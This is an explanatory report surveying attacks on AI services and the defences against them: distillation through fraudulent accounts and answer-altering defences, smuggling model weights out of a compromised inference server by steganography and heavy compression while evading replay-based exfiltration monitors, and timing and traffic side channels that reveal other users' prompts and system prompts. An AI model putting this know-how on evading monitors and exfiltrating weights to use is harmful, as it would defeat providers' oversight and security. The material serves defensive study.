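The software developer Simon Willison gives the dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5. *AI breakthroughs spur race for superintelligence* (2025) gives the dates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. TBPN Digest's *GPT-5 is facing a reverse DeepSeek moment* (2025) discusses GPT-5 shortly after its launch.

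Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain part of the mismatch. The company updated R1 in May 2025 (discussed in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already available. It also published a paper on V3.2 in 2025 (listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*). If the agencies meant the whole V3 and R1 families, most of the list becomes possible, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still fall outside the stated period, so either the period or the list is wrong.

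The error weakens one of the advisory's best-known claims, that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure, which had made DeepSeek a global story (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*), comes from the technical report on the original V3, and DeepSeek could not have trained V3 on models that did not yet exist. The error does not clear DeepSeek, however, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and both existed before V3.

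The claim about Kimi-K3 could be true, but the timing is tight. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on July 16. Moonshot would have had a few weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, so they could have influenced only the last stages of Kimi-K3's training. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that a developer with a working pipeline could do this in the time available.

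### How much distillation explains

China's embassy in Washington had already called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were more moderate in private when US officials raised the issue at a July 2026 meeting in Chengdu, though they defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reports that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

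Distillation is common worldwide and is not in itself illegal. Contract terms set by OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A provider can object to someone creating fraudulent accounts or evading a regional ban without objecting to distillation in general.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

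The technical evidence is closer to the second view. Developers train large models from scratch on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of answers could not replace that initial training. The answers could make a big difference later, when a developer teaches the model to reason or use tools and a few thousand good examples can help. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, the best student models also needed reinforcement learning, which requires computing power and expertise. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

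### Finding coordinated accounts

A single distillation request can look normal. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt becomes a sign of an attack when tens of thousands of variations on it arrive from hundreds of accounts, all testing the same skill. Providers therefore look for accounts that share payment methods, send similar prompts or become active at the same times.

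Spreading the queries over many accounts makes the copying much harder to detect. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes an earlier detector, PRADA, which raises an alarm when a sequence of queries departs from the pattern of normal use. A detector of that kind has little evidence to use if it examines each account separately.

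The advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and individual customers whose traffic resembles that of a large company. A startup that has just launched a product might show all three signs. If a provider had five million honest accounts, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 50,000, twice the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found.

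Javaheri and colleagues conclude from public reports that providers mostly discover coordinated campaigns after they have happened. Google's case is an exception, although its attackers used a recognisable instruction. To compare requests over weeks, a provider must also keep some record of them, which conflicts with customers' wish for zero data retention.

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had used most. The tighter checks burden students, researchers and small companies, who often rely on those programmes because they cannot pay full price. Checking the account holder also does little good if the holder is a reseller with thousands of unseen customers, or if the attacker is using a customer's stolen API key.

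### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning and withhold the full traces. This makes distillation less convenient but does not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues trained student models on traces reconstructed by expanding such summaries. The reconstructed traces only had to contain steps that a student could learn from, even if they differed from the teacher's actual reasoning.

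Javaheri and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to train an expander. They gave summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 to a weak open model and asked it to fill in the missing steps. They then trained a student on the result, first directly and then with reinforcement learning.

For Claude and GPT-5 mini, the researchers could compare a student trained on reconstructed traces with one trained on the full hidden traces, which they had obtained through a flaw in the providers' protections. Reconstructed traces can produce a weaker student after distillation alone, as they did in a parallel test on an open teacher, but the two students performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. The experiments covered only maths and small students, so the result may not hold for a large developer training an agent.

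When a provider hides a model's reasoning, honest customers can't check it to find out why an answer is wrong. OpenAI also bills them for the hidden reasoning tokens. Showing summaries has a separate benefit, because they can hide passwords and API keys that appear in the full trace.

### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the output so that it is still useful to a reader but harmful to a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. When the teacher is about to choose a token, the provider estimates how much training on each candidate would damage a student. It does not know which model the attacker is training, so it makes the estimate with a small model of its own. It then adds a multiple of that harm score to the token's logit:

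adjusted logit = original logit + λ × harm score

The number λ sets the strength of the effect. In this invented example, λ is 1.

| Token | Original logit | Harm score | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 57% | 33% |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 35% | 55% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 8% | 12% |

Token B was already plausible and becomes the most likely choice. Token C is just as harmful to the student but remains unlikely because the teacher gave it a very low probability to begin with. Over a long trace, many such small substitutions are meant to spoil the student's training while leaving the answer correct.

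The method also makes the teacher less accurate in practice. Libon and colleagues report that it cuts a student's accuracy on school-level maths problems by about 40% when the provider accepts a 20% drop in the teacher's. Few customers would accept a teacher that much worse. The altered traces also often contain repeated passages, and when the researchers deleted these before training, the student recovered a significant part of its lost accuracy.

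Reinforcement learning undoes much of the remaining damage to the student. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, students later trained with reinforcement learning performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The harm to students lasted only at the highest strength, which also made the teacher nearly useless.

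Readers can notice the changes even when the final answer is right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found ungrammatical sentences, meaningless tokens and endless repetition in traces altered by this method. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language even though the question was in English. Both papers propose less noticeable alternatives.

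A provider can instead let the model finish its reasoning and then rewrite it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this lowered student models' accuracy, while asking the teacher to write flawed reasoning from the start changed it by no more than 3%. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a distillation defence after reinforcement learning, so these newer methods may be less effective after it. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that let a provider recognise its own text in a student's training, but an attacker can often remove them by rephrasing the answers.

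Some providers already alter what their systems produce. Google says its real-time defences can degrade a student model's performance. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code showing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, could insert fake tool descriptions into its system prompt.

The advisory recommends altering answers only for suspected attackers, which spares most customers. Anyone wrongly suspected is harmed more, because they receive worse answers without knowing it and may act on them. Blocking an account or asking for identification at least gives an honest customer something to appeal against. The agencies also say that Chinese developers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect altered answers.

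If a model refuses to answer questions on a dangerous subject, a student model can't learn that subject from its answers. Anthropic restricts Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity, and Javaheri and colleagues report that this stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own hacking skills. The restriction also applies to security staff who need the model's help to defend their systems.

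## Smuggling weights out of a compromised inference server

Someone who breaks into an inference server can read the model's actual weights, rather than just imitate the model through distillation, but still has to get them out of the data centre. The weights of a leading model can fill several terabytes, and the provider can limit and inspect everything the server sends.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers an intruder who controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access and so can't copy them to a USB drive. The provider checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal output, such as text or images, so the intruder has to use steganography, hiding data inside something that looks ordinary. A model often has several suitable words to choose from, and its choice can carry a little hidden data.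 The intruder opens customer accounts, sends the service normal questions and collects the answers, each of which carries a small piece of the weights.

### Security levels and limits on outgoing data

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for companies that develop advanced models. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts and defined each level by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

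| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Under 1% of the weights' size per year, for researchers who run their own code on the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | 5% of the weights' size per year over all connections, enforced by hardware |
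| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB per month from a completely isolated network |

At SL4, RAND also recommends protected hardware for weights in use. In 2024, it considered SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to set out detailed requirements for that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research ideas, which an employee can leak in a short conversation.

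A limit on outgoing data has to allow for compression. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will keep only 4 bits of each weight, and to treat a model as at most a tenth of its actual size. The owner of a 1 TB model should therefore plan for a thief who needs to take 100 GB or less. RAND also warns that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

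Some of RAND's own examples are too generous. RAND suggests that a company could give up to 50 research accounts 1 GB of output each per month. Together, those accounts could take 600 GB in a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model and far above the suggested 1%.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about whether output limits are practical. Some considered them extremely useful, while others said they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. For a popular service, Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive 5,000 words, or about 3 TB of text a day in total. Their example model is 3.6 TB, so limiting yearly output to 5% of the model's size would allow 180 GB, which the service would use up in under 90 minutes.

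*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a provider instead applies the limit on outgoing data to each server separately, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could take a different piece of the weights from each. The paper also reports that Anthropic, where one of its authors works, limits outgoing data.

### How long the theft takes

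Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days a thief needs with a simple formula:

days = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

In one example, the target is a model similar to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. If the thief has 200,000 accounts, each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, and a tenth of those bits can carry hidden data, the thief collects 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing the full weights then takes 6,000 days, or 375 days after 16-fold compression.

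Services that produce images, speech or video send far more data to each user, which makes the theft much faster. These are the times for the same 200,000 accounts:

| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 6,000 days | 375 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours |
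| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

Brown and colleagues themselves assumed 32-fold compression, which would halve the times in the last column.

The assumed number of accounts is generous, at more than eight times the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to three distillation campaigns. With 24,000 accounts, stealing the compressed weights through text alone would take over eight years.

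The thief also has to avoid detection for the whole period. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^days. Brown and colleagues assume p = 0.1%, which gives the 375-day theft a 69% chance of success. At p = 1%, the chance falls to 2%. They had no data for estimating p, and their formula doesn't account for the higher risk of detection when a thief sends more data per day.

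### Compressing the weights

Providers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept much more damage from compression and repair the model later with extra training.

Brown and colleagues' method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest match from a shared list. For example, eight 16-bit weights take up 128 bits. If the list contains 256 typical groups, an 8-bit number can identify the nearest one, so the weights shrink 16-fold, not counting the list itself. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, for up to four rounds.

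The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They restored the compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the amount used to train the original. They then measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU, Brown and colleagues' method | MMLU, a standard compression method |
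|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 24.1% |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold. A model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6%, so the restored model's knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the extra training.

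MMLU understates the damage. At 1.15 bits, the model's average error in predicting web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The evidence on larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on MMLU when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers restored it with only a twentieth as much training. They suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and extrapolate that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold. They measured how closely the compressed Llama weights matched the originals, but did not fully test whether the model still worked.

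Compression also helps a thief less when the provider has already compressed the weights. Going from 4 to 1.15 bits per weight reduces their size only 3.5-fold.

Brown and colleagues tried to make a model's weights harder to compress by training them to have less regular patterns, but this increased the cost of compression by only 3–10%. They also considered a defence that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. However, a thief can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. The researchers cheaply recovered one layer this way, but found a whole model much harder to recover.

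### Replaying answers on a trusted server

A provider can also look for the hidden data. Simple filters can find long strings of numbers or unnatural text, but a careful thief can evade them by keeping the answers fluent. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have written each answer.

A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. In the proposed system, the provider logs all three with the answer. A separate, trusted server picks logged answers at random and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. It already has the complete answer, so it can check every position in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the answer again.

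An uncompromised server's answers do not always match the replay. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one the model picks. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens.

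The trusted server therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each mismatch, and accepts the plausible ones. A thief can hide data only where the check would accept more than one token. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries 1 bit and a choice between eight carries 3 bits, compared with about 16 bits if the thief could send any token in the vocabulary. The sum of these amounts is the most a thief could send without failing the check, whatever the hiding method.

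For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, this maximum was less than 0.5% of what an unrestricted thief could send, so theft would take at least 200 times as long.

The paper is unclear about how often the check wrongly flags honest tokens. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%), and the results do not settle which is correct. For honest 500-token answers, the higher rate would mean about five false flags per answer, and the lower rate would mean about one false flag in every 20 answers.

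Rinberg and colleagues illustrate the slowdown with a 1 TB model on a service that sends 1,000 GB a day. They write "Gb", which usually means gigabits, but their calculation works only with gigabytes. Neither they nor Brown and colleagues tested compression and replay together, so the last row below combines the two results.

| Situation | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| No compression or verification | 1 day |
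| Verification | 200 days |
| Verification and 16-fold compression | About 12 days |

Twelve days would give a provider little time to detect the intruder. If the 1 TB file already used 4 bits per weight, the thief could compress it only about 3.5-fold and would need about 57 days.

The 200-fold figure assumes that, without verification, the thief could fill all outgoing traffic with weights. A thief who has to keep the answers readable can use only part of that traffic. If that part is a tenth, as Brown and colleagues assume, the theft takes 10 days without verification, and verification slows it about 20-fold.

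The provider can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99. Finding at least 100 of them with the same confidence takes a sample of 12,460.

The system works only if the intruder can't alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict which answers the provider will check. An intruder who chooses the seeds can hide data in that choice, and the answers will still match the replay. The trusted server must also be safe from the intruder. It is easier to protect than the inference server because it can run slowly and needs to send out little more than its verdicts.

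### Combining evidence from many answers

One mismatch is weak evidence of theft. Rinberg and colleagues left providers to decide how to combine the evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on four open models.

The first was a simple alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' categories. They call a token dangerous if it is unlikely given the seed and also ranks low among the model's choices. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues added their own rule that the alarm goes off at the first dangerous token. They tested it on series of 250 answers against a simulated thief who did not know the seed. It missed every attack and went off in every honest series.

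The alarm missed the attacks because the thief always picked from the model's top few choices, so none of the tokens counted as dangerous. Honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, and a rounding difference at that point was enough to set off the alarm.

The second method, a sequential test, updates a running total of evidence after each answer. It uses the fact that mismatches in honest answers mostly occur where the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores, so a mismatch where the gap is wide is more suspicious. The researchers first measured how often honest answers contained mismatches at different gap widths, then tested whether new answers contained them more often.

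Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a wide-gap mismatch. The total starts at 1. With the largest adjustment the test allows, an answer that contains such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. At a mismatch rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total does not tend to grow. Five answers in a row with mismatches would raise it to about 5,000.

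The test keeps seven of these totals, each for a different gap width, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, however long the test runs. That guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving system remain like those the provider used to measure the honest rates.

The sequential test caught the thief who lacked the seed in all 1,000 series for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. The researchers made each model's series by resampling the same 250 answers, so the results are weak evidence of how the test would perform on other kinds of traffic.

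A thief who knows the seed can alter tokens only where the leading scores are nearly equal, which makes the changes look like rounding. This table shows how often the test detected such a thief within 250 answers, at three rates of hidden data:

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
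| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatches, which made stolen data easier to hide. Four models are too few to show that the design caused this, but the result is a concern because many large models use the same design.

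The thief who knows the seed is also the more realistic one, because an inference server normally needs the seed to choose tokens, and an intruder with full control of the server can read it. To prevent this, the provider has to keep the random numbers on a separate, protected system.

Even so, the rates that escape detection are too low for stealing a large model through text. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000 accounts in Brown and colleagues' example would need about 140 years to collect 1.8 trillion weights, even at 1.15 bits per weight. The simulated thieves also needed log-probabilities to decode the hidden data, and several providers no longer return them. A thief could steal weights without log-probabilities, but more slowly.

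Small secrets are much harder to protect. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers as long as those in the experiment. Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to open it.

Both replay studies tested only text, but Brown and colleagues estimate that images, speech and video could carry weights out much faster. They propose keeping the language model on a separate server from the systems that send finished media to users, and limiting the data that passes between them.

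### Identifying a stolen copy

If the theft succeeds, a forensic watermark can help the owner find out where and when it happened. The owner makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights, which together encode a short message. Brown and colleagues used a 128-bit message that recorded the time and the server. Adding it took 0.1 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so a provider could give each server's copy a different watermark.

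The watermark remained readable after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the encoded bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A thief who followed their method for stealing weights would compress the weights heavily and retrain the model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test.

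The owner needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the watermark. The watermark could therefore help trace a model that the thief publishes or that investigators seize, but not one that the thief runs only on private servers.

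## Inferring other people's prompts from timing and traffic

An attacker can learn something about other people's prompts without breaking into the server or reading the provider's logs. A customer of the same service can measure how quickly the server responds, and someone on the network can measure the encrypted answers as they pass.

The customer's method exploits the KV cache, which lets a server skip any prompt opening it has already processed. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed this on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 ms without the cache and 32.8 ms with it. If customers share a cache, an attacker can therefore send a guess and take a quick first token as a sign that someone else recently sent the same text.

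Shorter openings save less time, so ordinary variation can hide the difference. Suppose the first token takes 120 ms on average when the guess is in the cache and 150 ms when it isn't, and the attacker counts anything under 135 ms as a match. If times typically vary by 10 ms on a quiet server, the attacker is right about 93% of the time. If they vary by 100 ms on a busy one, the attacker is right about 56% of the time, little better than chance.

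Averaging 100 measurements would reduce the variation to 10 ms again, but the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache, so every repeat is quick whether or not anyone else sent that text. The attacker has to clear the cache between attempts, which also removes the victim's prompt.

### What three attacks recovered

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, got around this problem by attacking system prompts. A chatbot sends its system prompt with every question, so the attacker can put the prompt back in the cache by asking anything. Later studies often compare their attack, EarlyBird, with PromptPeek, from *I Know What You Asked* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), and InputSnatch, by Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024).

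| | PromptPeek | EarlyBird | InputSnatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker measures | Order in which responses return | Time to first token | Time to first token |
| What the attack assumes | The server gives priority to requests with long cached openings | The cache can match one token at a time; the attacker has similar prompts to learn from | The attacker knows the template that users fill in |
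| What it recovers | Whole prompts, templates or the details users enter | The opening words of a system prompt | The details users enter |
| Reported success | 95–99% of prompts, fully or partly | 89% accuracy in recovering tokens | 62% of disease names, 13.5% of symptom descriptions |

PromptPeek's success rates include partial recoveries. On 180 prompts from an online marketplace, the attack succeeded 87% of the time without background knowledge, but recovered only 56 prompts in full. An attacker who knows the template needs far fewer requests. In one example, the attack found a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests.

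EarlyBird recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens per prompt from the 100 system prompts, out of 200, on which it did best. Its 89% is not the share of each prompt that it recovered. The attack uses a language model to suggest the next token and takes ten timings of each suggestion. It needed about 111 requests per recovered token and gave up after 80 wrong suggestions in a row.

InputSnatch works even when a server matches text only in larger blocks. vLLM, a widely used serving program, uses blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker who knows nothing about the text has to guess 16 tokens at once, from about 10⁸³ possibilities. But if the attacker knows the text follows a template such as "Show transactions for account …", an eight-digit account number leaves only 100 million possibilities. Addagada notes that checking whether someone has asked about one particular account takes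 a single request.

Some services also have a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for similar questions. A match returns in milliseconds instead of seconds, so it is easy to detect. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find out that a user had asked about a named person with a particular illness. Five probes detected 95% of such requests, but also falsely matched 15% of requests about the same person with a different illness.

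### Caches in commercial services

In August 2024, Song and colleagues sent repeated prompts to 11 commercial services, and seven responded faster to the repeats. This showed that those seven cached prompts, but not that different customers shared the cache. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested for sharing by comparing response times for new prompts with those for prompts that another account had already sent. They used statistical tests to check whether the difference could be due to chance. They detected caching at eight of 17 providers, and at seven of those, including OpenAI, customers shared a cache.

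After the researchers notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their caching. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report that commercial APIs now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

Those limits don't separate people who use the same account. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that sent every user's files to DeepSeek through one developer's account, as many applications do. One user could upload a document, time the response and tell whether another user had recently submitted the same document, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate. A law firm's rival could use this to discover that the firm was working on a particular merger. Resellers create the same risk when they combine many customers in one account.

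### Attacks on busy servers

Most of these attacks ran with little other traffic on the server. Two studies from late 2026 tested how well timing works on a busy server. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (September 2026), Abu Bakar found that the signal became much weaker. Sun and Xiao found a way to recover it.

| Study | Hardware and model | Other traffic |
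|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One A100; 13 billion parameters | One user for the success rates; up to 1,000 simulated users in a separate test |
| Song and colleagues | Two A100s; 70 billion parameters, compressed | Only the victim's and attacker's requests |
| Abu Bakar | One GB10, a small desktop system; 8 billion parameters | Real users, plus up to eight programs sending constant requests |
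| Sun and Xiao | One L40S, a data-centre GPU; 8 billion parameters | Recorded traffic, replayed at 2.3–2.9 requests per second for half of capacity |

In a separate test by Wu and colleagues, the amount of text recovered fell sharply above 200 users, because the server ran short of memory and discarded cached prompts sooner. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second.

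Abu Bakar divided the average time saved by the typical variation. In the invented example above, this ratio is 3 on the quiet server and 0.3 on the busy one. On the real server, it fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending constant requests. Adding more programs made no statistically detectable difference.

In another experiment, Abu Bakar compared pairs of responses, one cached and one not. The cached response was faster 65% of the time with only the real users present, and 53% of the time when extra requests overlapped with about 60% of the measurements. The signal also collapsed on a pair of connected GB10 machines. Tests on SGLang, the serving program that PromptPeek and EarlyBird attacked, were inconclusive because SGLang was sharing hardware with another busy server.

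Sun and Xiao also found that a guess's own response time was a poor signal under load, so they timed other requests. A server processes a limited number of tokens in each step. If the limit is 2,000, for example, an attacker can send a 1,000-token guess followed by an unrelated 1,500-token request. If the guess is in the cache, the server has only 1,500 tokens to process and finishes in one step. Otherwise it has 2,500, and the unrelated request finishes a step later. On the L40S, a full step took about 156 ms, which is much easier to detect than the time saved on a short guess.

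To cope with other customers' traffic, the attacker sends a quick burst of small requests before and after the guess and counts the steps in which they finish. Sun and Xiao score the attack by its advantage, the share of cached texts it reports as cached minus the share of uncached texts it wrongly reports as cached. With the server at up to half of its capacity, the attack had an advantage of at least 0.98 from a single guess of 256 tokens or more. Timing only the guess gave an advantage of no more than 0.19 for 1,024-token texts at a quarter and half of capacity.

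Contention is therefore not a reliable defence, although it defeats the simpler attacks. Sun and Xiao's method can only test whether a complete candidate text is in the cache, and cannot reconstruct an unknown prompt. At three-quarters of capacity, its advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, partly because the server had discarded some of the victims' prompts. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service.

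The method can also reveal what a retrieval system fetched. In one test, a victim asked questions about a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the attacker tried to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. At half capacity, the attacker was right 85% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, though this attacker also knew when the victim had asked.

### Separating or disguising the cache

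Giving each tenant a separate cache prevents one tenant from detecting another's prompts, but the server then has to process the same prompt opening again for every tenant. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this delayed the first token by 2.3–8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3–38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured a delay of 44–46% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The delay depends heavily on how much text the tenants' prompts have in common.

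Addagada's system, KVGov, gets the same separation by changing how the server looks up cached text. The server normally identifies each block by a hash, a short code calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. KVGov adds a secret value, derived from the user's verified identity, when it calculates the first block's hash. The same text then has different hashes for different users, so one user's guess can't match another's prompt. The extra calculation takes about a millionth of a second, but the server loses as much sharing as it would with separate caches.

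Addagada tested the defence only in a simulation, where attacks failed by design, so the case for it depends on the cryptography. vLLM already offers a similar option. Addagada also suggests adding the secret only after the shared template ends. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching, though an attacker could still find out which template someone had used.

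Selective sharing keeps private text separate and shares the rest. SafeKV, the system proposed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*, classifies cache entries by sensitivity, and *CachePrune* (2026) also shares only the parts classified as harmless. If the classifier misses something private, an attacker can detect it. Sharing can still leak information when the classification is correct, because a public article about a rare disease is harmless in itself, but revealing that someone's question retrieved it may not be.

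Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, shares everything but disguises the timing when it detects probing. An attacker reconstructing a prompt has to try many continuations of the same opening. By default, Mirage lets a user try one continuation of a sensitive opening at normal speed. If the same user quickly tries another, Mirage delays the responses so that they look uncached.

| Attack, on a 14-billion-parameter model | Success without Mirage | Success with Mirage |
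|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| InputSnatch | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| OptiLeak, which reads the order of responses | 68.8% | 0% |

Ordinary requests stayed within 1.5% of their normal speed. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a sensitive request took 150 ms normally and 418 ms under attack. The server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches, because it still reused the cached text and delayed only the response.

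That reuse probably leaves Mirage open to Sun and Xiao's attack, although neither study tested this combination. The attack needs only one guess, which Mirage would let through, and it times the requests behind that guess, which still finish sooner. When Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence that perfectly disguised the guess's own timing, the attack still achieved an advantage of at least 0.96 by timing the other requests.

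Random delays added to every response had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, depending on the length of the text and the arrangement of the requests. Sun and Xiao also prove, more generally, that if customers can't detect one another's cached text at all, they can't get faster responses from it either. They recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. An application that serves many users through one account would have to tell the provider which users belong to each group, because the provider sees only the account.

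### Reading encrypted traffic

Someone monitoring the network can infer some of what an AI service sends its users without having an account. Encryption hides the words in a message but not its approximate length. Chat services usually stream an answer as the model generates it, and if each token travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can work out the token lengths from the packet sizes. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to infer the text from these lengths. They reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%.

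Grouping several tokens in each packet makes reconstruction harder, but the pattern of sizes and delays can still reveal the topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the encrypted answers of 28 models. They used 100 phrasings of a question on that topic and more than 11,000 unrelated questions.

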